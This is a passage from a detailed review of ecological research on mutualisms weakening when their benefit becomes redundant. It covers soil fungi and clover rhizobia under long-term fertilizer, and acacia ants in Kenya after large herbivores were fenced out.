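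Plants in their home soil with their home fungi formed more arbuscules than plants in mixed combinations. The fungi also grew more hyphae through their home soil, whichever plant they were with. Local combinations were more mutualistic than foreign ones at the two phosphorus-poor sites, and less parasitic at Cedar Creek. Johnson and colleagues concluded that plants and fungi adapt to each other and to the soil in ways that improve the supply of the scarcest resource.

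This partly supports the 1993 hypothesis, because it shows that soil fertility affects which partnerships work well. But the local fungi harmed local plants in local soil less than foreign fungi did, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Phosphorus is plentiful at Cedar Creek even without fertilizer, so on that version the local fungi should be especially bad partners. One possible explanation is that unfertilized plants at Cedar Creek are short of nitrogen, so they are not the well-fed plants of the hypothesis. Another is that the plants have had time to adapt to their fungi, which eight years of fertilizer would hardly allow. The comparison was between whole combinations, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the fungi.

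Other evidence on local advantage is mixed. *Home-field advantage*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that fungi help plants more when plant, fungus and soil share an origin than when all three differ. But *Origin matters* (2025) reports that common milkweed, a prairie plant, grew more with non-native fungi than with native ones. Compared with plants without fungi, it grew 6.3 times as much above ground with native fungi and 7.5 times as much with non-native fungi. Below ground, the figures were 6.4 and 9.4.

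The importance of phosphorus has held up better in tests of plant growth. Johnson and colleagues, who in 2014 linked a plant's gain to phosphorus shortage, also found that the relationship is most likely to be neutral or parasitic where nitrogen is the limiting nutrient. Where plants have enough light but are short of both nutrients, added nitrogen increases the amount of fungus but not always plant growth. *Dynamics of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal community structure and functioning* (2018) examined increasing doses of nitrogen in an alpine meadow on the Tibetan Plateau that was not short of phosphorus. Both the fungal community and its effect on plants changed, and the paper concludes that nitrogen can make the symbiosis parasitic in such places. That is a stronger result than Johnson's in 1993, when plants were still better off with fungi from fertilized soil than with no fungi.

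### Fertilized grasslands since 2020

Recent studies of fertilized grassland have mostly counted fungi without testing how well they help plants. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether the fungal community changes than on whether it becomes less helpful to plants.

The widest survey, *Nitrogen and phosphorus fertilization consistently favor pathogenic over mutualistic fungi* (Lekberg, Arnillas and colleagues, 2021), covered 25 grasslands on four continents after one to four years of fertilizer. Nitrogen and phosphorus together reduced the relative abundance of mycorrhizal fungi in soil by 33%, but neither nutrient had a clear effect alone. Root colonisation did not fall. Fungi that probably cause plant disease increased by 140% with both nutrients. Too few DNA sequences came from mycorrhizal fungi to show whether the mix of species had changed.

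The rise in disease fungi makes it harder to interpret tests that use soil as a source of mycorrhizal fungi. The 2008 pots received living soil, including any disease fungi in it. Johnson and colleagues gave every pot the same filtered wash of soil microbes, which should have reduced the differences between pots, but disease could still explain some of the poor growth with soil from fertilized plots. The 1993 counts of arbuscules and vesicles, however, point to a difference in the mycorrhizal fungi themselves.

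Lekberg and colleagues also suggest that the fungi may not have become worse. Fungi that grow mostly inside roots are poorer at collecting phosphorus but can protect against disease. If nitrogen increases disease, a plant might benefit from a fungus that provides less phosphorus but more protection, and an experiment in clean soil would detect only the loss of phosphorus. They call this speculation and ask for a test with fungi from nitrogen-fertilized soil that has enough phosphorus. If they are right, fertilizer changes what the plant needs from its fungi as well as how much it needs them.

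Results from a much longer experiment, on an Austrian hay meadow, differ from several earlier patterns. Since 1946, farm researchers there have cut the grass three times a year and replaced nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in different combinations. For *Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal families and exploration‐based guilds exhibit distinct responses* (2026), Jenab, Alteio and colleagues sampled the meadow after more than 70 years. The *Gigaspora* family was scarcer in plots without nitrogen, which is similar to the Konza result and the opposite of the Cedar Creek result.

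Phosphorus does not obviously explain the difference. If nitrogen favours this family by making phosphorus scarcer, the effect should be larger in plots without added phosphorus, but Jenab and colleagues found no significant sign of that. Nitrogen also reduced the amount of fungus in the soil with or without added phosphorus, while the 2014 work would predict an increase where phosphorus was short. With four plots per treatment, the study could have missed a modest interaction between nitrogen and phosphorus. It did not test plant growth, so it cannot show whether the fungi in any plot were better or worse partners.

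Potassium, which few other studies have examined, had the largest effect on the fungi inside roots. Plots without added potassium had up to half as much fungus in the roots, especially where nitrogen was abundant. The mixture of fungi in roots changed significantly only with potassium, while the mixture in soil changed mainly with nitrogen and phosphorus.

Studies elsewhere have found a similar difference between soil and roots. *Mowing Did Not Alleviate the Negative Effect of Nitrogen Addition* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that in Inner Mongolia, nitrogen reduced the diversity of mycorrhizal fungi in soil but not in roots. *Nitrogen addition alters soil fungal communities* (2023) also found much larger changes in soil than in roots. A plant trades only with the fungi in its roots, so soil surveys may exaggerate how much its partners have changed. Greenhouse tests may also exaggerate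 the change, because a seedling raised in sterile soil can partner only with the fungi the experimenter adds, while an established plant in the field may keep the fungi it has.

The cause of the shift is also in doubt. Nitrogen fertilizer often makes soil more acidic, and *Nitrogen induced acidification not N nutrient dominates* describes an experiment on a Mongolian steppe that added acid separately to distinguish the effect of acidity from that of nitrogen as a nutrient. Acidity did most of the damage to the fungi. Fertilizer could therefore favour fungi that tolerate acid, whether or not plants release less carbohydrate. The Konza and Cedar Creek plots in the 2008 study received ammonium nitrate, which acidifies soil unless something buffers it. Even in Austria, where the fertilizer contained lime as a buffer, plots with nitrogen were more acidic than plots without. The possible role of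 acidity weakens the case for Johnson's mechanism but does not cast doubt on her observation.

Farmland provides one more test of whether worse fungi supply less. *Soil cropping selects for nutrient efficient but more costly indigenous mycorrhizal fungal communities* compared fungi from four ploughed fields with fungi from neighbouring grasslands. Ribwort plantain grew less with the fungi from the fields but accumulated more phosphorus. This supports Johnson's view that intensive farming can favour fungi that reduce plant growth, but conflicts with her inference that such fungi deliver less. Fields and grasslands also differ in ploughing and crop choice, so fertilizer may not be the cause.

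### After the fertilizer stops

A change in the fungal community could outlast the rich soil that caused it. Corkidi, Rowland and colleagues (2002), in *Nitrogen fertilization alters the functioning of arbuscular mycorrhizas at two semiarid grasslands*, compared fungi from two sites. At Sevilleta in New Mexico, fertilizing had begun only two years earlier. At Shortgrass Steppe in Colorado, it had run from 1971 to 1975 and then stopped. At both sites, fungi from fertilized soil were worse partners for native grasses than fungi from unfertilized soil. The difference had appeared within two years at Sevilleta and was still present at Shortgrass Steppe after about 22 years without fertilizer.

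Leftover nitrogen is a less likely explanation for the Colorado result than it would be in the field, because the grasses grew in a greenhouse at set nitrogen levels. It is harder to rule out in *Labile Carbon Input Mitigates the Negative Legacy Effects of Nitrogen Addition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Chinese grassland. After nitrogen additions ended, all four plant species studied still had less dense fungal colonisation where past doses had been higher. Adding carbon to the soil, which encourages microbes to use up nitrogen, reversed this pattern in two of the species. At least in those two, some of the lasting effect may come from the soil rather than from a lack of better fungi.

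## Clover rhizobia after decades of nitrogen fertilizer

Most of the fungal experiments compared whole mixtures of fungi, because a mycorrhizal fungus needs a living plant and is hard to isolate. Rhizobia are easier to study because they grow on agar. A biologist can raise one strain from a single cell, give it to one plant and see how well the plant does. Biologists can therefore test whether the rhizobia themselves have become worse partners under fertilizer, and look for the genes responsible. Jennifer Lau, Katy Heath and their colleagues have done this with clover at the Kellogg Biological Station, a research site in Michigan.

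### The plots and the 2015 result

Since 1989, researchers at Kellogg have spread ammonium nitrate every year on six plots of former farmland that wild plants have recolonised. Each plot is 5 metres square and lies next to an unfertilized plot. The dose is 12.3 grams of nitrogen per square metre, similar to what farmers use. Unlike the fertilizer at Cedar Creek, ammonium nitrate supplies only nitrogen, so it replaces just what clover gets from its rhizobia.

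Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, tested whether the bacteria had changed. They put soil from every plot on seedlings of red, white and alsike clover in a greenhouse, then cultured bacteria from the nodules that formed, obtaining 28 strains from fertilized plots and 35 from unfertilized ones. The fertilized plots had been treated for either 20 or 22 years by then; the team's papers differ on the number.

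The researchers then grew each clover plant with a single strain. Plants with strains from fertilized plots had 17–30% less biomass, depending on the clover species. They also had fewer leaves and less chlorophyll, a sign that they were short of nitrogen. The poorer strains often produced plenty of nodules, so each nodule probably fixed less nitrogen.

The plants and growing conditions were the same for all the strains, so the difference had to come from the bacteria. The strains from fertilized plots did not form a separate branch of the family tree, so, unlike at Cedar Creek, one species had not replaced another. Weese and colleagues concluded that the rhizobia had evolved to be less beneficial.

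The University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* (2015) points out that the finding may matter little to farmers, who can add more fertilizer. It matters more for wild plants on land that receives nitrogen by accident, through field runoff or pollution from burning fossil fuels.

### Tracing the decline to a plasmid

Clover rhizobia usually carry their symbiosis genes on a plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the chromosome. Bacteria can pass copies of this symbiosis plasmid to one another, so a bacterium can acquire the ability to live in clover nodules, or a poorer version of that ability, from an unrelated neighbour.

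In *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen-fixing rhizobia*, Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016) built a family tree of the strains from each of four stretches of DNA, one on the chromosome and three among the symbiosis genes. If the bacteria had never exchanged DNA, the four trees should have matched. The three symbiosis trees were broadly similar but differed from the chromosome's tree, which suggests that symbiosis genes had moved between lineages.

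One tree, built from *nifD*, also predicted how good a partner each strain was. This gene codes for part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia. The tree had one branch of mostly good partners and one of mostly poor partners, and the two branches differed in a single amino acid at a point where parts of the enzyme meet. Earlier research had shown that changes at such points can alter how well bacteria fix nitrogen. Gordon and colleagues could read *nifD* in only 55 of the 63 strains, so the evidence was incomplete.

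They also estimated the age of the difference. Normal mutation rates would produce about four mutations in 22 years, but they found 19 informative differences between strains. The good and poor versions therefore probably existed before the experiment began, and fertilizer changed how common each was. Klinger, Lau and Heath (2016), in *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, reached a compatible result from a wider survey of the bacteria's DNA. Symbiosis genes on the plasmid explained part of the variation in partner quality, and the genes that differed between fertilized and unfertilized plots were in genomes that otherwise exchanged DNA.

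Vereau Gorbitz, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Plasmid transmission dynamics and evolution of partner quality in a natural population*, assembled complete genomes for 62 of the Kellogg strains without using a reference strain and found the symbiosis genes on the smallest of the four main plasmids. The team had previously assumed that these genes were on the largest plasmid, as they are in the reference strain used to piece together the DNA in the earlier genome work. Four strains had no symbiosis plasmid. Since the team had isolated every strain from a nodule, these four had either lost the plasmid in the laboratory or entered the nodule alongside bacteria that had one.

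The symbiosis plasmid comes in four subtypes. Subtypes A and B came mostly from unfertilized plots and mostly belonged to good partners. Subtype C was common in fertilized plots and mostly belonged to poor partners. Subtype D occurred mainly in a separate, rarer lineage of bacteria. Subtype frequencies differed significantly between fertilized and unfertilized plots, though only narrowly (P = 0.042). The plasmid's family tree strongly predicted partner quality, while the trees of the chromosome and the other plasmids did not.

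Vereau Gorbitz and colleagues also compared the plasmid's family tree with that of the bacterial chromosome. On a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 100 (complete disagreement), the two trees scored 99.6 on average. Two strains from the main lineage carried plasmids typical of the rarer one, which is direct evidence that the plasmid crosses between lineages.

The plasmids from fertilized and unfertilized plots differed throughout, not only in their symbiosis genes. Vereau Gorbitz and colleagues inferred that fertilizer had changed how common whole types of plasmid were. This makes it harder to conclude that the *nifD* mutation makes subtype C a poor partner, because the mutation could accompany some other feature that does.

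The result also makes it harder to distinguish partner turnover from partner evolution. A lineage of bacteria can persist while a poorer plasmid spreads through it. The Kellogg team calls this evolution because the genes within a bacterial population have changed. But the plasmids were probably there all along, and the poor ones became more common.

### The experiment after 33 years

When Weese and colleagues gave clover whole soil from the plots instead of single strains, the gap between fertilized and unfertilized plots was much larger, so poor strains could not explain all of it. One possibility is that good rhizobia had also become rarer. A test of single strains could not detect this because every plant gets a generous dose.

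In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) went back to measure both effects together. In July 2022, after 33 years of fertilizer, they took four soil cores from each of the 12 plots. They mixed soil from each core with water and put 2 millilitres of the mixture on the soil around each week-old seedling of white or alsike clover. They used each core on three plants of each species, for a total of 288 plants. None of the plants received nitrogen.

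After eight weeks the team weighed the shoots. They also sequenced bacterial DNA from the field soil, the pot soil, the soil clinging to the roots, and the nodules. Sequencing does not require growing bacteria in a laboratory, so it could detect rhizobia that the earlier collection had missed.

Plants that received soil from fertilized plots had 55% less shoot biomass. The DNA showed two changes in the bacteria that could help explain the difference.

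First, clover's main partner had become rarer. The most common rhizobial DNA sequence in the nodules matches the lineage of *Rhizobium leguminosarum* that dominated the earlier collection. Its share of the rhizobia and their close relatives was about three times lower in fertilized field soil than in unfertilized, and 1.7 times lower in the pots. Its share did not differ significantly around the roots or inside the nodules. Plants that formed nodules therefore tended to fill them with the same partner, whichever soil they had received, but plants were less likely to form nodules when that partner was scarce in the original soil.

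The rhizobia that clover mostly uses had become scarcer in the fertilized soil, but the genus *Rhizobium* as a whole had not declined, because other members had increased. Many of these were rare in clover nodules or absent from them. A survey that counted only the genus would not have detected the decline in clover's main partners.

The plasmids also changed. Bedwell and colleagues used the gene *nodA* to identify which subtype was present in each sample of nodules. Subtype C, the one associated with poor partners, was more than 28 times as abundant in nodules from the 24 plants given fertilized soil as in those from the 45 plants given unfertilized soil. This agrees with the team's earlier collection, which they had made some 15 years before and studied by different methods, so the shift was not a brief fluctuation.

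### How much of the loss comes from each change

To compare the two changes, Bedwell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from the 48 cores. One part used how common the main partner was in the field soil to predict whether plants formed nodules. The other predicted shoot weight from whether plants formed nodules, how common the main partner was, and whether subtype C dominated the nodules. The model expresses all effects on a common scale, in standard deviations of shoot weight.

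| Influence on the plant | Effect on shoot weight (standard deviations) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More of the main partner, acting through nodule formation | +0.33 | Both steps significant |
| More of the main partner, acting in other ways | +0.11 | Not significant (P = 0.44) |
| Nodules dominated by subtype C | −0.25 | Just short of significant (P = 0.069) |

Bedwell and colleagues call the sum of the main partner's two effects, 0.44, the ecological effect. The evolutionary effect is the 0.25 from subtype C. They concluded that each process accounted for roughly half of the lost benefit.

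"Roughly half" is a generous reading of 0.44 and 0.25, which at face value are a split of about 64% to 36%. Bedwell and colleagues describe them as similar because the difference was not statistically significant, but with 48 cores a considerable difference could go undetected. The figures also measure how strongly each factor is related to growth across all the cores. Calculating how much of the 55% loss each factor caused would also require accounting for how far fertilizer had shifted it.

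The claim that both changes matter has better support. In a simpler comparison outside the model, plants whose nodules contained mostly subtype C were significantly smaller, whether or not their soil came from a fertilized plot. The earlier tests of single strains also showed that poor partners reduce growth even when there are enough of them.

It is not entirely clear which bacteria changed. Several closely related species share the DNA sequence that Bedwell and colleagues used to identify the main partner, so that partner may be more than one species. They also could not confirm that these bacteria carried subtype C, because they sequenced the plasmid gene separately from the chromosome.

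The soil also contained other microbes that affect plants, including any mycorrhizal fungi and disease organisms in the plots. The model did not include them, so some of the 55% may be unrelated to rhizobia. A scarcity of potential partners may also matter less in a field than it did in the pots, where each seedling received only 2 millilitres of muddy water. Roots in a field reach much more soil over a much longer time.

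### A cost that appears when the need returns

The plants in this experiment needed rhizobia far more than clover in a fertilized plot does. The 55% is how much growth a plant loses when it suddenly has to rely on its bacteria again, as it would if the fertilizer stopped. It does not show that clover in the fertilized plots is growing 55% less because of its rhizobia.

In those plots the loss may be small or absent. In a test on *Acmispon strigosus*, a wild annual legume, the difference between effective and ineffective rhizobia was greatest when nitrogen was scarce and disappeared when it was plentiful. Lau, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium presence*, report the same pattern at Kellogg in unpublished data. They add that strains from fertilized plots never outperformed the others, even with plenty of nitrogen, so the bacteria do not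 seem to have adapted to help clover in rich soil. In some other experiments, the effect of nitrogen depended on the particular plants and bacteria.

Lau and colleagues also tested how less helpful rhizobia affect a whole plant community. They planted 180 large pots of low-nitrogen potting mix with seedlings of ten species from the Kellogg plots: three clovers, four grasses and three other wildflowers. Some pots received rhizobia from fertilized plots, some received rhizobia from unfertilized plots, and some received none.

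After ten weeks, soil in pots with rhizobia from fertilized plots contained about 10% less ammonium, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, than soil in pots with rhizobia from unfertilized plots. Pots with no added rhizobia had 25% less ammonium than pots with strains from unfertilized plots, but did not differ significantly from pots with strains from fertilized plots. Clover with strains from fertilized plots probably took more nitrogen from the soil to make up for getting less from its bacteria. Leaf measurements also suggested that this clover got less nitrogen from its bacteria, although a combined test of those measurements was not significant.

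The clover weighed about the same in all three treatments. The main change was in its neighbours, as the other wildflowers weighed 27% more and the grasses 4% more with the poorer rhizobia. The clover's unchanged weight is hard to reconcile with the 17–30% loss when it grew alone. Competition may reduce the benefit that clover gets from good rhizobia, since even adding rhizobia increased its weight by only a non-significant 6% or so. The result may also have a more mundane explanation, because the roots filled the pots, which can hide differences in growth, and some bacteria may have spread into the pots that were supposed to have none.

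### Why the poorer rhizobia spread

The usual explanation is that well-fed clover does less to favour good partners, as the wild onions did when phosphorus was plentiful. Vereau Gorbitz and colleagues found less variation among the good plasmids than among the poor ones. This might mean that selection in the unfertilized plots keeps removing inferior versions, and fertilizer would weaken that selection.

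Direct tests of this explanation give it only partial support. *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes a soybean experiment in which Toby Kiers and colleagues found that added nitrate made nodules smaller and reduced the success of the bacteria inside, in the same proportion for better and worse partners. If that is typical, nitrogen reduces what all rhizobia receive, but better partners keep their advantage. However, Kiers and colleagues created the worse partners artificially, by changing the nitrogen gas around the nodules. A strain that naturally fixes less nitrogen may keep some of the resources it saves, an advantage these bacteria may not have had.

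Nitrogen also makes grasses and other plants grow faster and shade the clover, which then has less carbon to give its bacteria. These plants also crowd out the clover, and legumes have declined in the fertilized Kellogg plots. Rhizobia there may spend more generations in the soil without a host, when they don't benefit from fixing nitrogen for clover. *Long-term nitrogen deposition reduces the diversity of nitrogen-fixing plants* reports a similar decline in the number of nitrogen-fixing species, based on repeated surveys of European and US forests where nitrogen from pollution has accumulated.

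In the field plots, all these changes happen together. *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment*, from the symbiosis research programme GEMS, aims to separate their effects. The results are in Mackenzie Caple's doctoral dissertation, *Cooperation Under Changing Conditions* (2025). Caple filled greenhouse containers with plants and field soil, and varied nitrogen, light and the number of legumes in every combination. After a year, Caple tested how well the soil microbes from each container helped plants grow.

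No single change made the microbes much worse, but any two or all three together did. Light had the strongest effect. This may explain why legumes can still discriminate between partners in short experiments with nitrogen alone, while clover rhizobia decline in a fertilized field. It also means that a plant's lower need for nitrogen is only part of the cause at Kellogg. Fertilizer also leads to the loss of light and hosts, which have little to do with how much any one clover plant needs its bacteria.

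However, soil microbes can become less helpful even when their hosts are not scarce. Lau and colleagues mention an earlier study in which this happened while an invading legume became more common over several decades. The legume itself may have caused the decline by enriching the soil with nitrogen, though a build-up of disease organisms could have had the same effect.

Nitrogen could also favour poorer partners by changing how bacteria compete in the soil, regardless of what plants do. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that other rhizobia may have outcompeted clover's main partner in the fertilized plots. Their samples show the result of 33 years of change but not which process produced it.

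### Places where rhizobia did not decline

In an Ontario experiment, Simonsen, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria*, put slow-release fertilizer on eight small plots for one growing season and left eight unfertilized. They then tested rhizobia isolated from the plots on black medic, a common wild relative of alfalfa. Rhizobia from the fertilized plots benefited the plants more than those from the unfertilized plots, the opposite of the Kellogg result.

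But when the team isolated 191 strains of rhizobia and gave each to five plants, the strains from fertilized plots were better partners, with their plants producing more flowers and fruit. These strains also responded more strongly to fertilizer when grown without a plant, which suggests that the fertilizer had favoured bacteria that could use it directly.

Simonsen and colleagues concluded that rhizobia were unlikely to explain the poor growth in whole soil. Something else in the soil must have harmed the plants, or the strains must behave differently in mixtures. The 55% loss at Kellogg also came from whole soil, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing it to rhizobia. The evidence against the rhizobia is stronger at Kellogg, however, because single strains from fertilized plots also performed worse there.

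The two experiments differed in fertilizer as well as length. The Ontario fertilizer contained phosphorus, potassium and other nutrients in addition to nitrogen. Phosphorus can lead legumes to form more nodules, so the plants may have continued to reward beneficial rhizobia. One season is also little time for shade or a loss of legumes to have much effect.

Longer exposure to nitrogen does not always cause a decline. Wendlandt, Gano-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Wild legumes maintain beneficial soil rhizobia populations despite decades of nitrogen deposition*, found that the rhizobia of *Acmispon strigosus* had remained beneficial in places that had received nitrogen from pollution. Lau and colleagues think the plant community may explain the difference. If nitrogen harms rhizobia mainly by making their hosts scarce, the rhizobia should stay helpful wherever the hosts remain common.

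Caple also tested hog peanut, a wild woodland legume, with soil microbes from sites that differed naturally in nitrogen. When nitrogen was plentiful, rhizobia from nitrogen-rich sites formed a greater mass of nodules than rhizobia from poor sites, but the plants did equally well with either. Caple took the greater nodule mass as evidence that the bacteria had adapted to rich soil, and found no evidence that the plants had adapted to the nitrogen level of their home sites. However, when given extra nitrogen, plants from rich sites shifted resources from their rhizobia to reproduction, while those from poor sites did not. A host that can make this shift may lose less when it no longer needs its partner.

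Schmidt, Weese and Lau found that crop management on farmland had little effect on how much rhizobia benefited their hosts. *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* notes that crop management changes soil structure and organic matter as well as nitrogen, and that these other changes could hide an effect of fertilizer.

### Whether good partners return

When Lau discussed the early results with the LTER Network, a group of long-term research sites that includes Kellogg, she said nobody knew whether the rhizobia would become cooperative again if the fertilizer stopped. There was some reason to expect they would, because the fertilized plots still contained rhizobia of widely varying quality, and clover in poor soil should again favour the better ones. In 2022 Lau and colleagues thought a rapid recovery was possible if enough of this variation remained.

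In Caple's experiment, some of the greenhouse containers received soil from plots fertilized for 33 years and were then given no more nitrogen. The microbes did not become more beneficial to plants. Microbes from other soil had become less beneficial within a year in the same experiment, so partner quality seems easier to lose than to regain.

One year in a greenhouse can't rule out a slower recovery. Good strains from nearby soil could also reach a field more easily than a greenhouse container. But the result fits the findings for fungi at Shortgrass Steppe, which were still poorer partners long after the fertilizer stopped.

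If part of the problem is that good partners are rare, adding some back might help. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that even low-quality rhizobia could improve clover's growth where plants are failing to form nodules. But if other rhizobia have displaced clover's main partner from the soil, they may displace it again after it is reintroduced. Adding more of the main partner would also do little about subtype C if bacteria already in the soil can pass that plasmid to the added bacteria.

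## Acacia trees and their ants after large herbivores were fenced out

Whistling-thorn acacias in East Africa house and feed ants, which defend the trees by attacking browsing animals. Fencing out the browsers makes this defence redundant, much as fertilizer makes the nutrients supplied by soil fungi and rhizobia redundant. After ecologists in Kenya put up fences in 1995, the trees inside gave their ants less housing and food, and an ant species that exposes trees to wood-boring beetles then spread.

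### The trade between tree and ant

The whistling-thorn (*Acacia drepanolobium*) makes nectar in glands near the base of its leaves. Some of its thorns have a swollen, hollow base up to 5 centimetres across, where ants can nest. At the Mpala Research Centre in central Kenya, nearly every tree taller than a metre has one resident ant colony.

Four ant species compete for the trees. The table combines figures from two papers led by the ecologist Todd Palmer, *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (2008) and *Synergy of multiple partners, including freeloaders, increases host fitness* (2010).

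| Ant | Share of trees | Nests in | Use of nectar | Ants that respond when someone disturbs the tree | New beetle scars per tree in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crematogaster mimosae* | 52% | Hollow thorns | Heavy | 17.6 | 1.4 |
| *Crematogaster nigriceps* | 15% | Hollow thorns | Heavy | 15.0 | 0.4 |
| *Tetraponera penzigi* | 17% | Hollow thorns | None (destroys the glands) | 5.4 | 4.5 |
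| *Crematogaster sjostedti* | 16% | Beetle tunnels in the stem | Very light | 1.3 | 6.6 |

*C. mimosae* is the most common ant and one of the two strong defenders. The other, *C. nigriceps*, bites off buds and growing tips, which keeps its tree from touching trees with hostile colonies. It also destroys flower buds, so the tree cannot reproduce while this ant lives on it. *C. sjostedti* barely defends its tree and hardly uses what the tree offers.

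### Ten years without browsers

The Kenya Long-term Exclosure Experiment has 18 plots at Mpala, each 200 by 200 metres, in three blocks. Palmer et al. used 12 of them. Six were open to all wildlife, and the other six had kept out all wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms since 1995, including elephants, giraffes, eland and gazelles. Cattle grazed in some of the plots, but they do not eat this acacia.

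Huntzinger, Karban and colleagues (2004), in *Relaxation of induced indirect defenses of acacias following exclusion of mammalian herbivores*, examined 144 trees and found that after seven years, fenced trees already had about 25% fewer working nectar glands and 25% fewer hollow thorns than unfenced ones. The trees seem to take more than a year to cut back, since trees outside the fences that no animal had browsed for about a year offered ants as much as trees with fresh bite marks.

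In 2005, after ten years of fencing, Palmer et al. surveyed trees between 1.8 and 3 metres tall. The fenced trees again offered fewer rewards. These trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, so already mature when the fences went up. The difference therefore came from individual trees adjusting to the lack of browsing, not from a new generation of trees that offered less.

Fencing also changed which ants occupied the trees. *C. mimosae* held over 30% fewer trees inside the fences than outside, and its colonies were 47% smaller on average. *C. sjostedti* held twice as many trees and had become the most common ant. The other two species held about the same share as before. As in the fertilized plots at Cedar Creek, some partner species had become more common while others declined.

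The *C. mimosae* colonies that remained were also worse partners. When the researchers disturbed a tree, half as many ants came out to defend it. This may only reflect colony size, since a colony with half the workers can send out only about half as many. But Palmer et al. also found the ants tending scale insects on 19.4% of branches inside the fences, compared with 9.7% outside. Scale insects suck the tree's sap and excrete a sugary liquid that ants drink. With less nectar available, the ants seem to have taken more of their sugar from the tree's sap.

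Palmer et al. considered whether *C. sjostedti*, which eats many insects, had spread because fencing gave it more prey. They found no significant difference in the number of insects and similar animals between fenced and open plots. The loss of rewards explains the pattern better, because *C. mimosae* depends on nectar and hollow thorns, while *C. sjostedti* depends on neither.

### How the trees lost protection from beetles

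*C. sjostedti*, the ant that had become most common inside the fences, was bad for trees. Palmer et al. followed more than 1,750 marked acacias over eight years. Those with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than trees with any of the other ants and died about twice as often.

Long-horned beetles are the likely reason. Their larvae bore into the stem, and *C. sjostedti* raises its young in the tunnels. To test whether the ant encourages the beetles or only fails to stop them, researchers removed the ants from some trees. Over the next 18 months, beetle attacks were 77% lower on trees without *C. sjostedti* than on trees that kept it. This suggests that the ant encourages the beetles, because removing an ant that only failed to stop them should have made no difference. *C. mimosae* and *C. nigriceps* appeared to protect their trees from beetles.

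*C. mimosae* had therefore been defending the trees against both browsers and beetles in return for a single supply of nectar and housing. The fences ended the need for defence against browsers but not against beetles. The trees could not reward beetle defence separately, so when they reduced their nectar and housing, they lost some protection from beetles. Many ended up with an ant that makes beetle attacks more likely.

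A tree can make this mistake because it seems to adjust its defences only in response to browsing. In *Effects of natural and simulated herbivory on spine lengths of Acacia drepanolobium*, Young, Stanton and Christian (2003) studied the tree's ordinary spines, which also deter browsers. After five years, new spines on fenced trees with *C. mimosae* were 35–40% shorter than those on browsed trees. The team then cut a few centimetres off the tips of some branches to imitate browsing. Within a year, those branches grew spines more than three times as long as before, but the response did not spread to the rest of the tree.

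On trees with *C. nigriceps*, spines did not shorten inside the fences. This ant prunes the same parts of the tree that a browser would eat, and the tree apparently responds to both in the same way. The pruning may also keep the tree producing rewards for the ant. In the 2004 study, fenced trees with *C. mimosae* had 45% fewer nectar glands than browsed ones, while those with *C. nigriceps* had only 14% fewer, although the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. Beetle larvae damage the wood inside the stem rather than the shoot tips, so their damage may not prompt the tree to produce more rewards for its ants.

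### Whether the trees were worse off overall

The figures for growth and death compare trees with different ants, not fenced trees with unfenced ones. Fencing also has a large direct benefit, because it stops big animals from eating the trees. Fenced whistling-thorns were about twice as likely to reproduce as unfenced ones. In the 2005 survey, fenced and open plots had similar densities of trees in the size range that Palmer et al. studied. Later, as elephants became more common in the region, the density of whistling-thorns fell only in the open plots (Young, Kimuyu and colleagues, 2021, *Naïve plant communities and individuals may initially suffer*). So the arrival of a worse ant has not wiped out the fenced trees, and they may well have gained on balance from the loss of browsers.

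A fairer test of the trees' response would compare them with fenced trees that had kept feeding *C. mimosae* at the old rate, but the experiment had none. When researchers removed each of the three *Crematogaster* species for four and a half years, the trees grew more, reproduced more, or both. A tree that cuts its rewards therefore keeps resources it can use to grow or reproduce. It is also more likely to host *C. sjostedti*, which comes with twice the chance of dying over eight years. That risk could easily outweigh the benefit, but nobody has measured both on the same trees.

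### When the browsers come back

The spine experiment suggests that a tree can restore its own defences fairly quickly, but its former ants will probably take longer to return. Only 8–10% of trees change ants in a normal year, and *C. mimosae* would have to retake trees from *C. sjostedti*, the strongest competitor of the four ant species. More nectar would help *C. mimosae*, since nectar seems to let it dominate where browsers are present.

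On 19 July 2014 a fence broke, and for 12 days elephants could enter plots they had been kept out of for about 20 years. Young, Kimuyu and colleagues later examined 348 trees in two of those plots and 202 in three plots that elephants had always been able to use. Trees taller than 4 metres had significantly more damage in the formerly fenced plots, but smaller trees showed no significant difference.

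Elephant damage was more than twice as high on trees with *C. sjostedti* as on other trees. The ant may not account for all of that, because it tends to live on large trees, which elephants damaged more in general. Fenced trees also had shorter spines. Still, the result resembles the one for clover, where the harm from poorer rhizobia appeared when plants needed them again, because a fenced acacia with a weak defender loses little to elephants until one gets in.

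The most direct evidence on reversal comes from an experiment in a different part of Mpala that kept large mammals out for 18 years and then removed the fences (Coverdale, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026, *Responses of African Savanna Trees to Large Herbivore Extinction and Rewilding*). The changes in individual trees largely reversed, though there were still more trees than before the fencing. But these plots are on red, sandy soil with other species of acacia, so the experiment does not test the partnership between whistling-thorns and their ants.

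Young, Kimuyu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they planned to reverse some of the original treatments, which could provide that test. The Kenya Long-term Exclosure Experiment's list of publications, *KLEE Publications*, runs to 2026 and includes a dissertation in progress on how bringing herbivores back affects vegetation and soil microbes. None of the titles listed is about the recovery of the ants.

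### A poor partner at one age can be a good one at another

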